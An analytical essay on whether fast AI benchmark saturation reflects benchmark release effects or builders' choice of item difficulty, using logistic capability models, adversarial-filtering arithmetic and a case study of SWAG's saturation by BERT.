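# How the choice of difficulty confounds fast AI benchmark saturation

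## What fast saturation is taken to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and the score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. Developers quote these scores when they announce a model, and investors and regulators rely on them to judge how quickly AI is improving.

Even the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time, tends to do badly on a newly released benchmark. The best score reported at release is the starting score. Later models improve on it until the benchmark reaches saturation, the point at which top models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. Definitions of saturation vary. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both that the leading models tie statistically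 and that their scores approach the ceiling. They call a tie at lower scores stagnation, since a better method may still break it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80% accuracy, and by that test 27 of the 52 benchmarks it covers were saturated. This test is looser, because a model at 80% is still easy to tell apart from one at 95%, and it makes the same benchmark appear to saturate sooner.

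Benchmark lifetimes have become short by any definition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, starts from the observation that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months.

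### The inference and the missing comparison

When scores on a new benchmark climb quickly, some people conclude that its release must have sped up progress. Truong, Wang and colleagues make this inference in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They write that public benchmarks "fueled rapid progress", and their example is GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tests that saturated within a year of its launch. A release effect is faster progress on an ability caused by publishing a benchmark for it.

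The GLUE example gives a launch date and a saturation date, but not how fast models would have improved at the same language tasks if GLUE had stayed private. If they would have improved just as fast, the release effect is zero, however steep the curve. Without knowing that counterfactual rate, we can conclude from a fast rise only that the improvement came after the release.

To test for a release effect, a builder could in principle write two matched benchmarks, publish one, keep the other secret, and run each new frontier model on both. A gap between the two curves would be evidence of the effect. The unpublished benchmark would not stay completely secret, though, because, as Truong and colleagues point out, testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Hiding only the test questions of a publicly known benchmark is a much weaker substitute. Of the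 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, the four with private test sets fared no better than the public ones, but their builders had still announced them, so developers could aim at them.

The development of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, happened to come closer to the counterfactual of an unpublished benchmark. Models must recreate an existing program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but whose code they cannot read. On a 2026 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that he had planned MirrorCode as a very hard test, and that models had saturated many of its early tasks before it was released. Its publication cannot have caused that, though other coding benchmarks, already public, may have pushed developers in the same direction. This is also a single case, and Adamczewski may simply have misjudged how hard the tasks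 were.

General progress in AI is the obvious possible confound, meaning a factor that could produce a fast rise in scores without the cause being tested. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recalls jumps in ability around GPT-4, then with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and recently with coding agents. Each jump let models do tasks that builders had thought hard, on several benchmarks at once, so the release of any one of those benchmarks is unlikely to have caused it.

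General progress alone does not explain why a score goes from almost zero to almost perfect in months. The difficulty the builder chose also matters. Suppose two builders write tests of the same ability on the same day. One picks items that the best model narrowly misses, and the other picks items far beyond its ability. Models then improve at a steady rate that neither test affects, so the release effect is zero for both. The test made of near misses saturates within months and appears to have spurred research, while scores on the harder test stay near zero for years and it appears to have failed. Choosing or keeping items according to how hard they are for current models is called difficulty selection, and it can make scores rise fast even when progress is ordinary.

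### Why builders aim just beyond the frontier

Builders have good reasons to prefer near misses. A test that every model passes cannot rank the models, and neither can a test that every model fails. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as a formula for the discriminating power *d* of a single item:

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and *c* is the capability of the frontier. The term *z* runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the item leaks into training data or as developers tune their models to similar items. The function φ has a single peak, at zero. An item that has not leaked therefore separates models best when its difficulty matches the frontier's capability, and less well when it is easier or harder than that. Since *c* keeps rising while θ is fixed, an item that is maximally informative today becomes less so once a better model arrives.

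Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer and fewer people can write the questions. They point to the higher pay that highly skilled evaluators receive on micro1, a platform for expert labor. If the assumption is right, cost also gives a builder on a budget little reason to make a benchmark harder than necessary.

If benchmark builders only wanted to rank models, they would choose items at the frontier, where the best models get some right and some wrong. But they also want attention, which pushes them to choose harder items. Dan Hendrycks, who contributed to the widely used benchmarks MMLU and MATH, and Thomas Woodside advise builders on this in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which they drafted in 2022. They recommend designing the measure so that performance counts as low, since researchers who see a score of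 90% will assume that not much of a problem remains. They also recommend concentrating on whatever current systems find most difficult and removing the parts that models have already solved. But they want the paper introducing the benchmark to show that a new method can beat a trivial baseline, so that the task doesn't look hopeless. A benchmark with low scores that someone has already managed to raise slightly is much like one whose scores are about to rise quickly.

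In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 reports that people who build benchmarks are still often told to make launch scores as low as possible, and objects to this advice. One person who gives it is Ofir Press, a co-creator of the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench. A launch at 0% goes viral as proof that language models cannot do some task. But a benchmark on which every current model scores zero cannot rank them, so builders who aim that low give up some measurement today in exchange for publicity and room to measure later progress.

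### Three ways to make a benchmark hard

A builder can choose a hard subject and accept whatever difficulty comes with it. GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, was built this way. Its builders had experts try one another's questions and, as Burnham recounts, could tell that the chemistry questions were very hard for physicists. A builder may still use knowledge of what models do badly to choose the subject. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares the older recipe of short, text-only, easily graded questions obsolete and recommends looking where models still struggle, for instance at images. In its example, the staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each one. The top models scored around 40%. A builder who works this way picks an area where models are likely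 to be weak and doesn't need to sort individual questions by a model's answers.

A builder can instead delete the items that models solve, by collecting a large pool, running a model on it, and keeping only the items the model gets wrong. Adversarial filtering means using a model's successes and failures to decide what stays in a dataset, and the model used is called the filter model. The method can also be applied to parts of items. HellaSwag, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, used it to pick wrong answers that would fool a model. Scores on HellaSwag later rose close to the maximum.

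shash42 shows with a small calculation how deletion can mislead. Take a pool of questions of which a frontier model gets 70% right, throw those away, and publish the remaining 30%. The filter model's score on the published set is 0%. Now test a new model that is no better, but whose mistakes fall on different questions at random. Its expected score is 70%. The leaderboard has gone from 0% to 70%, and nothing has improved. As shash42 readily admits, real models do not err independently, and many of the discarded questions may have been easier in a way that holds for every model. The true distortion lies somewhere between none and the full 70 points, and how large it is depends on how much of each failure was bad luck. Some of it certainly can be. A programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) adds a task to a personal benchmark only if a leading model has failed it, and then checks whether a reworded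 prompt, or merely a second run of the same one, will make it pass. Where a second run is enough, the next model to take the test may get credit for an advance that never happened.

Builders can also have people write items against a model. The writer drafts a question, sees the model's answer, and revises until the model gets it wrong. Adversarial NLI, a 2020 test of whether a statement follows from a passage, was built this way. This method doesn't start with a large pool of items to filter, but the abandoned drafts are much like the solved items that filtering discards. With practice, though, writers learn the model's particular weak spots, and the finished set may rely on them. A successor without those weak spots could then do much better on the benchmark while being only slightly more capable overall.

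### Who believes in a release effect, and who doubts it

People who build benchmarks, or want more of them, often take the release effect as given. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, wants tests that the best models fail "by design", arguing that the failures will focus research and engineering on the missing skill. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter*, a summary of its advice to the US government, says that benchmarks "accelerate progress toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The foundation runs its own benchmark and was asking for public support for benchmarking, so it has an interest in the claim. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that models may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark for that ability exists. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), from the European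 Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the more modest claim that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development. They could do that without speeding it up, since effort that goes toward one skill may have been taken from another.

Some people who fear advanced AI share the belief and regret it. In the forum discussion of *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026), Michael Dickens called faster AI development by far the biggest downside of benchmarking. He suggested that benchmarks help companies learn how to build more powerful systems, and that they attract investment by making growth in capabilities more visible. Nick Laing expected a slight speedup and added that a clear target feeds the race to be at the top. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected the capability measurements she planned to fund to bring superhuman AI closer, but judged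 the benefits larger. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) reports that she asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether the funding would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way. Because the question was about the overall balance, the replies don't show how many of them believed in the release effect itself.

Charlie Steiner's forum post *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain...* argues that a benchmark is useful to anyone building an AI because it shows them where they can improve. One doubtful reply suggests that the leading laboratories already have plenty of internal tests, so a public one mostly informs everybody else. Another says capabilities are "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" and that adding more is extremely unlikely to make a significant difference.

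Neither camp bases its case on a measurement of what would have happened without the benchmark's release. They disagree about mechanisms, which would have different observable effects. If a benchmark works by showing developers where their models are weak, progress should speed up on the tested ability and much less on others. If it works by drawing money into the industry, every ability improves at once, and even comparing a published benchmark with a secret twin would not detect the effect. Developers may also respond with targeting, training or tuning models to do well on a particular benchmark or its type of task. The score then rises faster than the ability, so even a rise caused by the release would overstate the release effect.

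## How the chosen difficulty sets the time to saturation

Few benchmarks have a comparable unpublished version, but we can calculate how fast a benchmark's scores would rise if publishing it had no effect. That rate depends on how far the benchmark's difficulty exceeds the ability of frontier models, how much its items vary in difficulty, and how quickly models improve in general. These must all be measured on one scale, such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

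### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores are close to 0% for models far below that difficulty and close to 100% for models far above it. The difficulty slope, α, sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The slope is steep when the items are of similar difficulty, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

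The formula is close to those of item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because only average scores are available for many of them. They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer, and found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. The fit uses no release dates or data on computing power, so it cannot build in a trend over time.

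The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measure everything else against it. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among the models that set a new record when they appeared, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year of progress is therefore about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimate changes little when the researchers drop benchmarks at random, but it falls to 0.42 when they add the sparse results from before 2023.

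Assuming a single pace is probably a simplification. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's slope to change once, it rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. That 1.95-fold increase is just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Their method is also prone to false positives, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

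Newer data make it more likely that the change is real. Epoch AI now maintains a rescaled version of the fit, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Fourteen points are roughly 0.6 units on the older scale, so 0.55 is still a reasonable figure to use.

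The fit gives each model one capability number, although models have different strengths. Claude models score higher than the fit predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. The fit probably also overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues point out, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet and low scores reveal little about where the steep part of the curve begins. A forecast based on an overestimate would put saturation too late. If scores then rose faster than forecast, it would be easy to attribute the difference to the benchmark's release.

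### From one score to another

Suppose the frontier has capability *C*₀ when a benchmark comes out and gains *g* units a year. After *t* years its score is

*s*(*t*) = σ(α(*C*₀ + *gt* − *D*))

The logit function, logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), undoes σ. Applying it to both sides gives

logit(*s*(*t*)) = α(*C*₀ − *D*) + α*gt*

The first term on the right is the logit of the starting score, which does not change. The second grows by α*g* every year. So while the score itself follows an S-curve, its logit rises in a straight line, and the time from a score *s*₀ to a higher score *s*₁ is

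*t* = [logit(*s*₁) − logit(*s*₀)] / (α*g*)

Now assume there is no release effect, so that *g* is 0.55 whether or not anyone publishes the benchmark. Take a slope of 5 and a starting score of 10%. The logits of 90% and 10% are about 2.20 and −2.20, which makes a difference of 4.39. Dividing by 5 × 0.55 gives 1.6 years, or 19 months. Other starting scores and a shallower slope give very different times:

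| Starting score | Time to 90%, α = 5 | Time to 90%, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 months | 28 months |
| 10% | 19 months | 48 months |
| 2% | 27 months | 66 months |

Real benchmarks have slopes like these. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two have the same difficulty on the index, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Those slopes are roughly 5 and 2 on the older scale, though the conversion is loose because Epoch AI has since changed its fitting method. When a model moves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains those 10 index points in under nine months. Someone who saw only the 47-point and 20-point gains on the two leaderboards might well conclude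 that researchers had worked harder on ARC-AGI.

The table also shows that a benchmark with a lower starting score takes longer to saturate. A benchmark saturates fast only if its items are just beyond what frontier models can solve, and the starting score alone does not show how far beyond they are. With a slope of 5, a score of 2% means the frontier is 0.78 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and reaching 50% takes about 17 months. With a slope of 2, reaching 50% from the same score takes three and a half years.

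The shape of the curve can also mislead, because scores rise at different rates even when models improve at a constant pace. With a slope of 5, going from 2% to 10% takes a little over seven months, and so does going from 30% to 70%. A benchmark can therefore look nearly impossible while it gains 8 points, then appear to show a breakthrough when it gains 40 in the same amount of time.

These times are rough estimates. For the rise from 10% to 90% with a slope of 5, the confidence interval on the pace alone gives a range of 16 to 23 months. The pace before April 2024 gives 30 months and the pace after it gives 15, so two identical benchmarks could have had very different lifetimes depending on when they came out. Multiple-choice scores must also first be corrected for guessing. With four options, a raw score of 40% is a fifth of the way from chance to perfect, and the time from there to a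 raw 90% is 14 months rather than the 11 in the table.

Times to saturation are least certain when the starting score is very low, because they then depend on the tail of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. If the line is as steep as the logistic curve is at its midpoint, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 14 months and the rise from 2% to 90% takes 15. On the logistic curve, they take 19 and 27 months. Because the data don't show which is right, a benchmark with a slope of 5 could go from 2% to 90% in a year and a half even if its release did nothing to speed up progress.

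### Faster progress or more similar items

In the formula for the time to saturation, the slope and the pace appear only as a product. If a benchmark climbs from 10% to 90% in just under ten months, twice as fast as in the table, there are two possible explanations. Its slope could be 5, and its release could have doubled the pace of progress from 0.55 to 1.1. Or the pace could have stayed at 0.55, and the slope could be 10 because the items are unusually alike. Both explanations predict the same score on every date, so testing more models as they come out would not show which is right.

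A steep curve may reflect fast progress or a narrow range of difficulty, and one benchmark's scores are not enough to tell which. Ho and colleagues similarly warn that seeing many benchmarks saturate in quick succession may be misleading evidence of acceleration in AI as a whole, because the raw scores don't show the slopes or how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another.

Combining many benchmarks helps with part of the problem, because their slopes can then be compared. If the same two models differ by 10 points on one benchmark and by 40 on another of similar difficulty, the second has the steeper slope. This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but the units of capability and difficulty still do. Multiplying all the slopes by some number and dividing all the capabilities and difficulties by it gives identical predictions. Fixing WinoGrande's slope at 1 sets the scale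 by convention, so the figure of 0.55 units a year is meaningful only relative to WinoGrande.

A combined fit can also hide a release effect. Suppose that publishing a benchmark makes the skill it tests improve twice as fast as everything else. Each model has only one capability number, which mostly reflects its results on other benchmarks, so the extra progress can only show up as a steeper slope for this benchmark. If the benchmark's items really give it a slope of 5, the fitted slope would be 10. A high fitted slope can therefore come from similar items, a release effect, or targeting.

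*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a check relevant to targeting. It compares benchmarks created since 2024 on which a leading AI developer had reported a score with those on which none had. If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those benchmarks. They did, by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap of similar size, so this one may be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't measure the release effect, since outsiders could see and use the benchmarks in both groups.

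A better way to separate the slope from the pace is to run older models on the benchmark. Models finished before a benchmark came out cannot have benefited from its release. If they span a wide range of capability, plotting their scores against their capability on other benchmarks gives the curve that the items alone produce. Later models show no sign of a release effect if they stay on this curve, but scores well above it suggest a release effect or targeting. The method works less well for a filtered benchmark, because the filter model and its close relatives do worse on it than their general capability would predict.

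Item difficulty can also be estimated without using models. *Phantom Gains* (2026) and similar studies select problems by how often a model solves them, but *CurveShift* (2026) argues that estimating difficulty from model responses is circular when the aim is to learn how capability relates to difficulty. It instead uses difficulty labels that people assigned before anyone had tested a model. Such labels could show whether a benchmark's items are bunched at similar difficulties, though imperfectly, because people and models often find different items hard.

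The same ambiguity may affect the estimated pace of the whole field. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) suspects that a change in benchmarks explains part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Using Epoch AI's code, he finds that benchmarks released from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the slope of earlier ones. When he turns off a setting that pulls all the slopes toward zero, the ratio rises to about 2.

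If the formula is right, steeper benchmarks don't distort the estimates of models' capabilities, because the fit attributes the extra steepness to the benchmarks. But the formula assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching, and Lewis doubts this. He also observes that many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at these, so the scale may have come to favor them.

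Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speedup on four measures and found one on three, including the index and a measure based on how long tasks take people. The exception was WeirdML, which has a shallow slope. Lewis takes this as mild support for his view. Epoch AI's explanation is that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

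Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive. A real acceleration that coincided with steeper benchmarks would look the same, and some old benchmarks may have low fitted slopes only because most recent models score near their ceilings. The dispute over how much of a benchmark's rise to credit to the models matters less for predicting when it will saturate. That time depends on the product of slope and pace, which the benchmark's own scores show directly once they have started to rise.

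### What filtering does to the curve

A builder influences the slope by choosing which items to include. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for someone writing 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark separates models very finely near that level of difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. If their difficulty varies a lot, the benchmark covers a wide range of models, but the results at any given level are noisy because only a few questions fall there. A builder who wants to rank today's leading models therefore has reason to write similarly difficult questions, and the resulting benchmark will saturate quickly.

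Deleting the items that models solve has a less obvious effect, which a deliberately crude example shows. In this example, a pool of items is spread evenly from difficulty 0 to difficulty 2, and a model solves every item below its capability and none above it. Frontier capability stands at 1 and rises by 0.55 units a year.

| Items the builder keeps | Starting score | Time to 90% | Points gained per month |
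|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool (0 to 2) | 50% | 17 months | 2.3 |
| Only items the frontier fails (1 to 2) | 0% | 20 months | 4.6 |
| Only items just beyond the frontier (1 to 1.4) | 0% | 8 months | 11.5 |

Removing the easy half lengthens the time to 90% from 17 months to 20. Models still solve each hard item on the same date as before, but the score rises twice as fast because the already solved items no longer make up half of the total. The filtered score goes from 0% to 90% in almost the same time as the score on the whole pool takes to go from 50% to 90%. A reader who sees only the filtered curve could easily believe that the benchmark's release had triggered the rise.

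This filtering therefore makes scores climb more steeply without making the benchmark saturate sooner. For a short lifetime, the builder also has to leave out the hardest items, as in the last row of the table. Few builders would do that on purpose, but it can happen in other ways. A question that is far too hard for models may also be too hard for the people checking the answer, so it never enters the pool. The rising cost of harder questions, which Esposito and Zhang assume, can also exclude the hardest ones. And someone who writes questions against a model can stop as soon as the model fails, with no need to make the question harder.

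A model's chance of solving an item rises gradually with capability rather than jumping at one exact level, so even 1,000 equally hard items would produce an S-curve. Making items closer in difficulty can steepen a benchmark's curve only up to the slope for a single item. The real contrast between a narrow and a wide benchmark is therefore smaller than in the table, but in the same direction.

### Luck in the filtering run

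The crude example also leaves out luck. A builder who keeps only the failures from a single run keeps some items that the model would usually get right, and the model solves many of these on a second attempt. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a result selected for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. In shash42's calculation, a benchmark jumped from 0% to 70% because the next model's errors were independent of the first one's. Giving the items different odds of success shows how much of such a jump comes from luck and how much from differences between models.

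In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, a model has a 90% chance of solving each of the first 500 and a 10% chance of solving each of the others, so it scores 50% on average. The benchmark builder runs the model once and keeps only the items it fails. On average, that leaves 500 items, 50 from the easy half and 450 from the hard half. The model's score on these items in the filtering run is 0% by construction.

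If the same model takes the filtered test again, with the items unchanged, it should solve 45 of the 50 easy items and 45 of the 450 hard ones. That is 90 out of 500, or 18%.

Another model that is just as good now takes the filtered test. It too has a 90% chance on half of the original pool and a 10% chance on the rest, but which items are easy for it has nothing to do with which were easy for the first model. The filter has not selected against this model, so it scores 50%, as it would on the full pool. On a leaderboard it would appear to have gained 50 points over its predecessor, even though it is no better.

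When the two models share only some of their errors, the new model's score falls between the scores for fully shared and unrelated errors. If half of the items were equally hard for both models and difficulty on the rest were unrelated, the new model would score 34%. Experiments that change only the filter model can measure how much the errors of actual models overlap.

Builders can reduce the part due to luck by running the filter model several times. If they keep only items that it fails twice, about 410 remain, and its expected score on a third run drops from 18% to 11%. More runs bring this close to 10%, the model's true success rate on the items it finds hard. The other model still scores 50%, because repeated runs only identify the first model's weak spots more accurately. Turning off the randomness in the filter model's answers would make a rerun reproduce the 0% exactly, but some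 of the failures might still be accidents of wording that a slightly different version of the model would not repeat.

These jumps can shorten the apparent lifetime of a benchmark considerably. A score of exactly 0% has no logit, so the formula gives no time. With a slope of 5, a starting score of 2% gives a prediction of 27 months to reach 90%. The 18% that the filter model would get on a rerun gives 16 months, and the unrelated model's 50% gives less than 10. If the benchmark then saturated after 10 months, its release might seem to have brought saturation forward by 17 months, although the entire difference comes from an artificially low starting score.

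*Phantom Gains*, an audit of self-improvement in AI models, shows how to deal with the luck. It kept problems that a model had solved in between 25% and 75% of eight attempts, then retested the model on all of them with 128 fresh attempts and used only the new results as its baseline. The average solve rate rose only from 52% to 55%. A small change is expected, because the selection cut off both the easiest and the hardest problems, and the errors at the two ends should largely cancel. In a benchmark that keeps only problems the model failed, the errors don't cancel, because they all make the starting score too low.

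A benchmark builder could do the same by rerunning the filter model on the finished set and reporting that result as the starting score. In the example, this would replace 0% with 18%. The remaining difference, between 18% and 50%, comes from weaknesses particular to the filter model. The builder would have to test other models of about the same ability, not used in the filtering, to detect it.

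## SWAG: questions filtered against weak models

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI invented adversarial filtering to build SWAG, a test of whether a model can tell what is likely to happen next in a video. The test has 113,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers' best model scored 59% (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018). Eight weeks later, Google's BERT scored 86%, about as well as people do.

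Each question comes from two consecutive captions of a YouTube clip or a movie. The tested model receives the first caption and the opening noun phrase of the second, then picks one of four endings. The right ending is normally the rest of the real caption, and a language model generated the wrong ones. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the wrong endings, she smiles with someone to the music, watches the dancers from the crowd, or sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

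### Replacing the easy endings

Zellers and colleagues avoided human-written wrong answers because people leave clues in them. On SNLI, an earlier dataset of that kind, a simple program that looks only at words and short phrases scores 67%, against a baseline of 34%. Machine-written text has telltale habits too, and adversarial filtering is supposed to weed them out. It works in rounds:

1. A language model generates 1,023 different endings for every context, and the builders assign nine of them to it as its current wrong endings.
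2. The builders split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They train a filter model on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. They run the filter model on the other 20%. A wrong ending is easy if the filter model rates it below the real one. In each context, the builders replace two easy endings with unused ones that the filter model rates higher.
5. They go back to step 2 with a new random split, and stop when the filter model's accuracy no longer falls.

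The split changes every round, so each context eventually lands in the test portion. The finished dataset should therefore be hard for this type of model no matter how someone divides it into training and test questions.

The filter model was a committee of four small networks. One used the lengths of the context and ending and the probabilities a language model assigned them. Another averaged numerical representations of the words in the second sentence, and a third detected telling runs of two to five words. The last received only the 100 most common words, with every other word replaced by its part of speech. Zellers and colleagues kept the committee shallow to remove stylistic clues, which shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video, while keeping endings that are wrong because they describe something implausible.

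The committee's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. For the first 100 rounds, the builders filtered only against the network that used lengths and probabilities, which did little to lower the full committee's accuracy. That accuracy dropped substantially only after they added the other three networks to the filter. So even while SWAG was being built, endings that one model got wrong were still fairly easy for a slightly better one.

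Crowd workers then saw each context with six endings, the real one and five that had passed the filter. They rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish and picked the best two. The real ending was among those two 74% of the time. In those cases the builders kept the question but dropped any generated ending that the worker had rated best or called gibberish. These checks removed many questions that confused people. The filter changed only the wrong answers, so no question was removed because a model had solved it, unlike in shash42's example.

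### Eight weeks to human level

Guessing gets a quarter of SWAG's questions right. The best model at launch, ESIM+ELMo, got 59.2% after training on SWAG's own training questions. ESIM is a network for comparing two sentences, and ELMo supplies it with word representations learned from a large body of text. On a sample of 100 questions, a majority vote of five crowd workers scored 88%, and an expert, the paper's first author, scored 85%. The 88% is only a rough ceiling because, with so few questions, it could easily be off by six points in either direction.

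In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a network on books and English Wikipedia, mainly by having it predict hidden words, then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of one particular task. The larger version, BERT-Large, scored 86.3% on SWAG's test questions. *Common Sense Reasoning on SWAG*, an archived leaderboard, dates SWAG's paper to August 16, 2018 and BERT's to October 11, so by the 80% rule in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, SWAG had saturated in eight weeks. Later models had little room to improve. RoBERTa reached 89.9% in July 2019 and DeBERTa 90.8% in June 2020.

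### SWAG's role in BERT's design

Nothing in the BERT paper suggests that SWAG influenced the model's design, although eight weeks was long enough for it to do so. Pretraining BERT took four days, so Devlin and colleagues could have seen SWAG in August and still changed the design before October. SWAG is one of eleven tasks on which they report results, and they adapted BERT to it by adding a single vector of parameters. They present BERT's main innovation, using the words on both sides of a gap, as the remedy for a limitation of earlier models. They gave the smaller version, BERT-Base, the same size as GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, so that the two could be compared. When they removed parts of the pretraining or changed the model's size, they measured the effect on other datasets, not on SWAG.

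One part of BERT's pretraining does resemble SWAG. The model also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in a text or was picked at random from elsewhere, which is close to choosing what happens next. Devlin and colleagues justify this task more generally, because question answering and inference depend on how two sentences relate. They also connect it to earlier training methods, at least one of them from 2017, and show that it helps on question answering and inference datasets.

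SWAG therefore probably served only as a test, and reporters understood it that way at the time. In the New York Times article *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, Metz (2018) treated the result as a sign that computers were learning language in general ways. He wrote that BERT "was not even designed to take the test".

### Clues in the generated endings

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019), by the team that built SWAG, investigated why SWAG had saturated so quickly by training and testing BERT-Large on altered versions of the questions. Removing the context lowered BERT's accuracy only from 86.7% to 74.8%. Without its context, the piano question no longer mentions a stage or a piano, and the model has to choose among four things that someone might do. Keeping the context but shuffling the words of each ending lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. With no context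 and shuffled endings, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than ESIM+ELMo had scored on the intact questions.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) had already found much the same a month after BERT came out. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, they got 70.0% from BERT with the endings alone and 80.9% with the context. Both figures are lower, perhaps because they used BERT-Base, for which Devlin and colleagues report 81.6%. They also still found repeated words and other marks of machine-written text in the generated endings.

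When BERT picks the right ending without seeing the context, it may sometimes be using real knowledge. In a question about a man pouring egg batter into a pan, one wrong ending has him stirring dough into a kite, which is absurd in any context. SWAG's builders deliberately kept such endings. Picking the right ending from scrambled words is weaker evidence of common sense, although dough and a kite look odd together in any word order. Adding the context also raised BERT's score by 11 or 12 points in both studies, so BERT made some use of it.

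To find out where the clues came from, Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering on the YouTube captions with BERT-Large as the filter model. When they used endings from SWAG's original generator, a small, older type of language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, and too many of these had traces BERT could detect. With endings generated by GPT, the same filtering brought BERT's accuracy below 30%, close to chance. A stronger filter alone would not have made SWAG hard for BERT, so they also replaced the generator for the successor dataset, HellaSwag.

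### The effect of the training questions

SWAG's release did give BERT's developers useful training data. The *SWAG* website (2018) offers 73,000 training questions and 20,000 validation questions for download and keeps another 20,000 for blind testing. BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat ESIM+ELMo, which had used the full training set, but it needed more than 16,000 to approach human performance.

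In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested models that had not been trained on SWAG. They joined each ending to its context and counted the ending that produced the most probable text, after adjusting for length, as the model's answer. The table compares their results with the scores Devlin and colleagues report after training on SWAG.

| Model | Without SWAG training | With SWAG training |
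|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | not tested | 59.2% |
| GPT | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| BERT-Base | 63.1% | 81.6% |
| BERT-Large | 68.3% | 86.3% |

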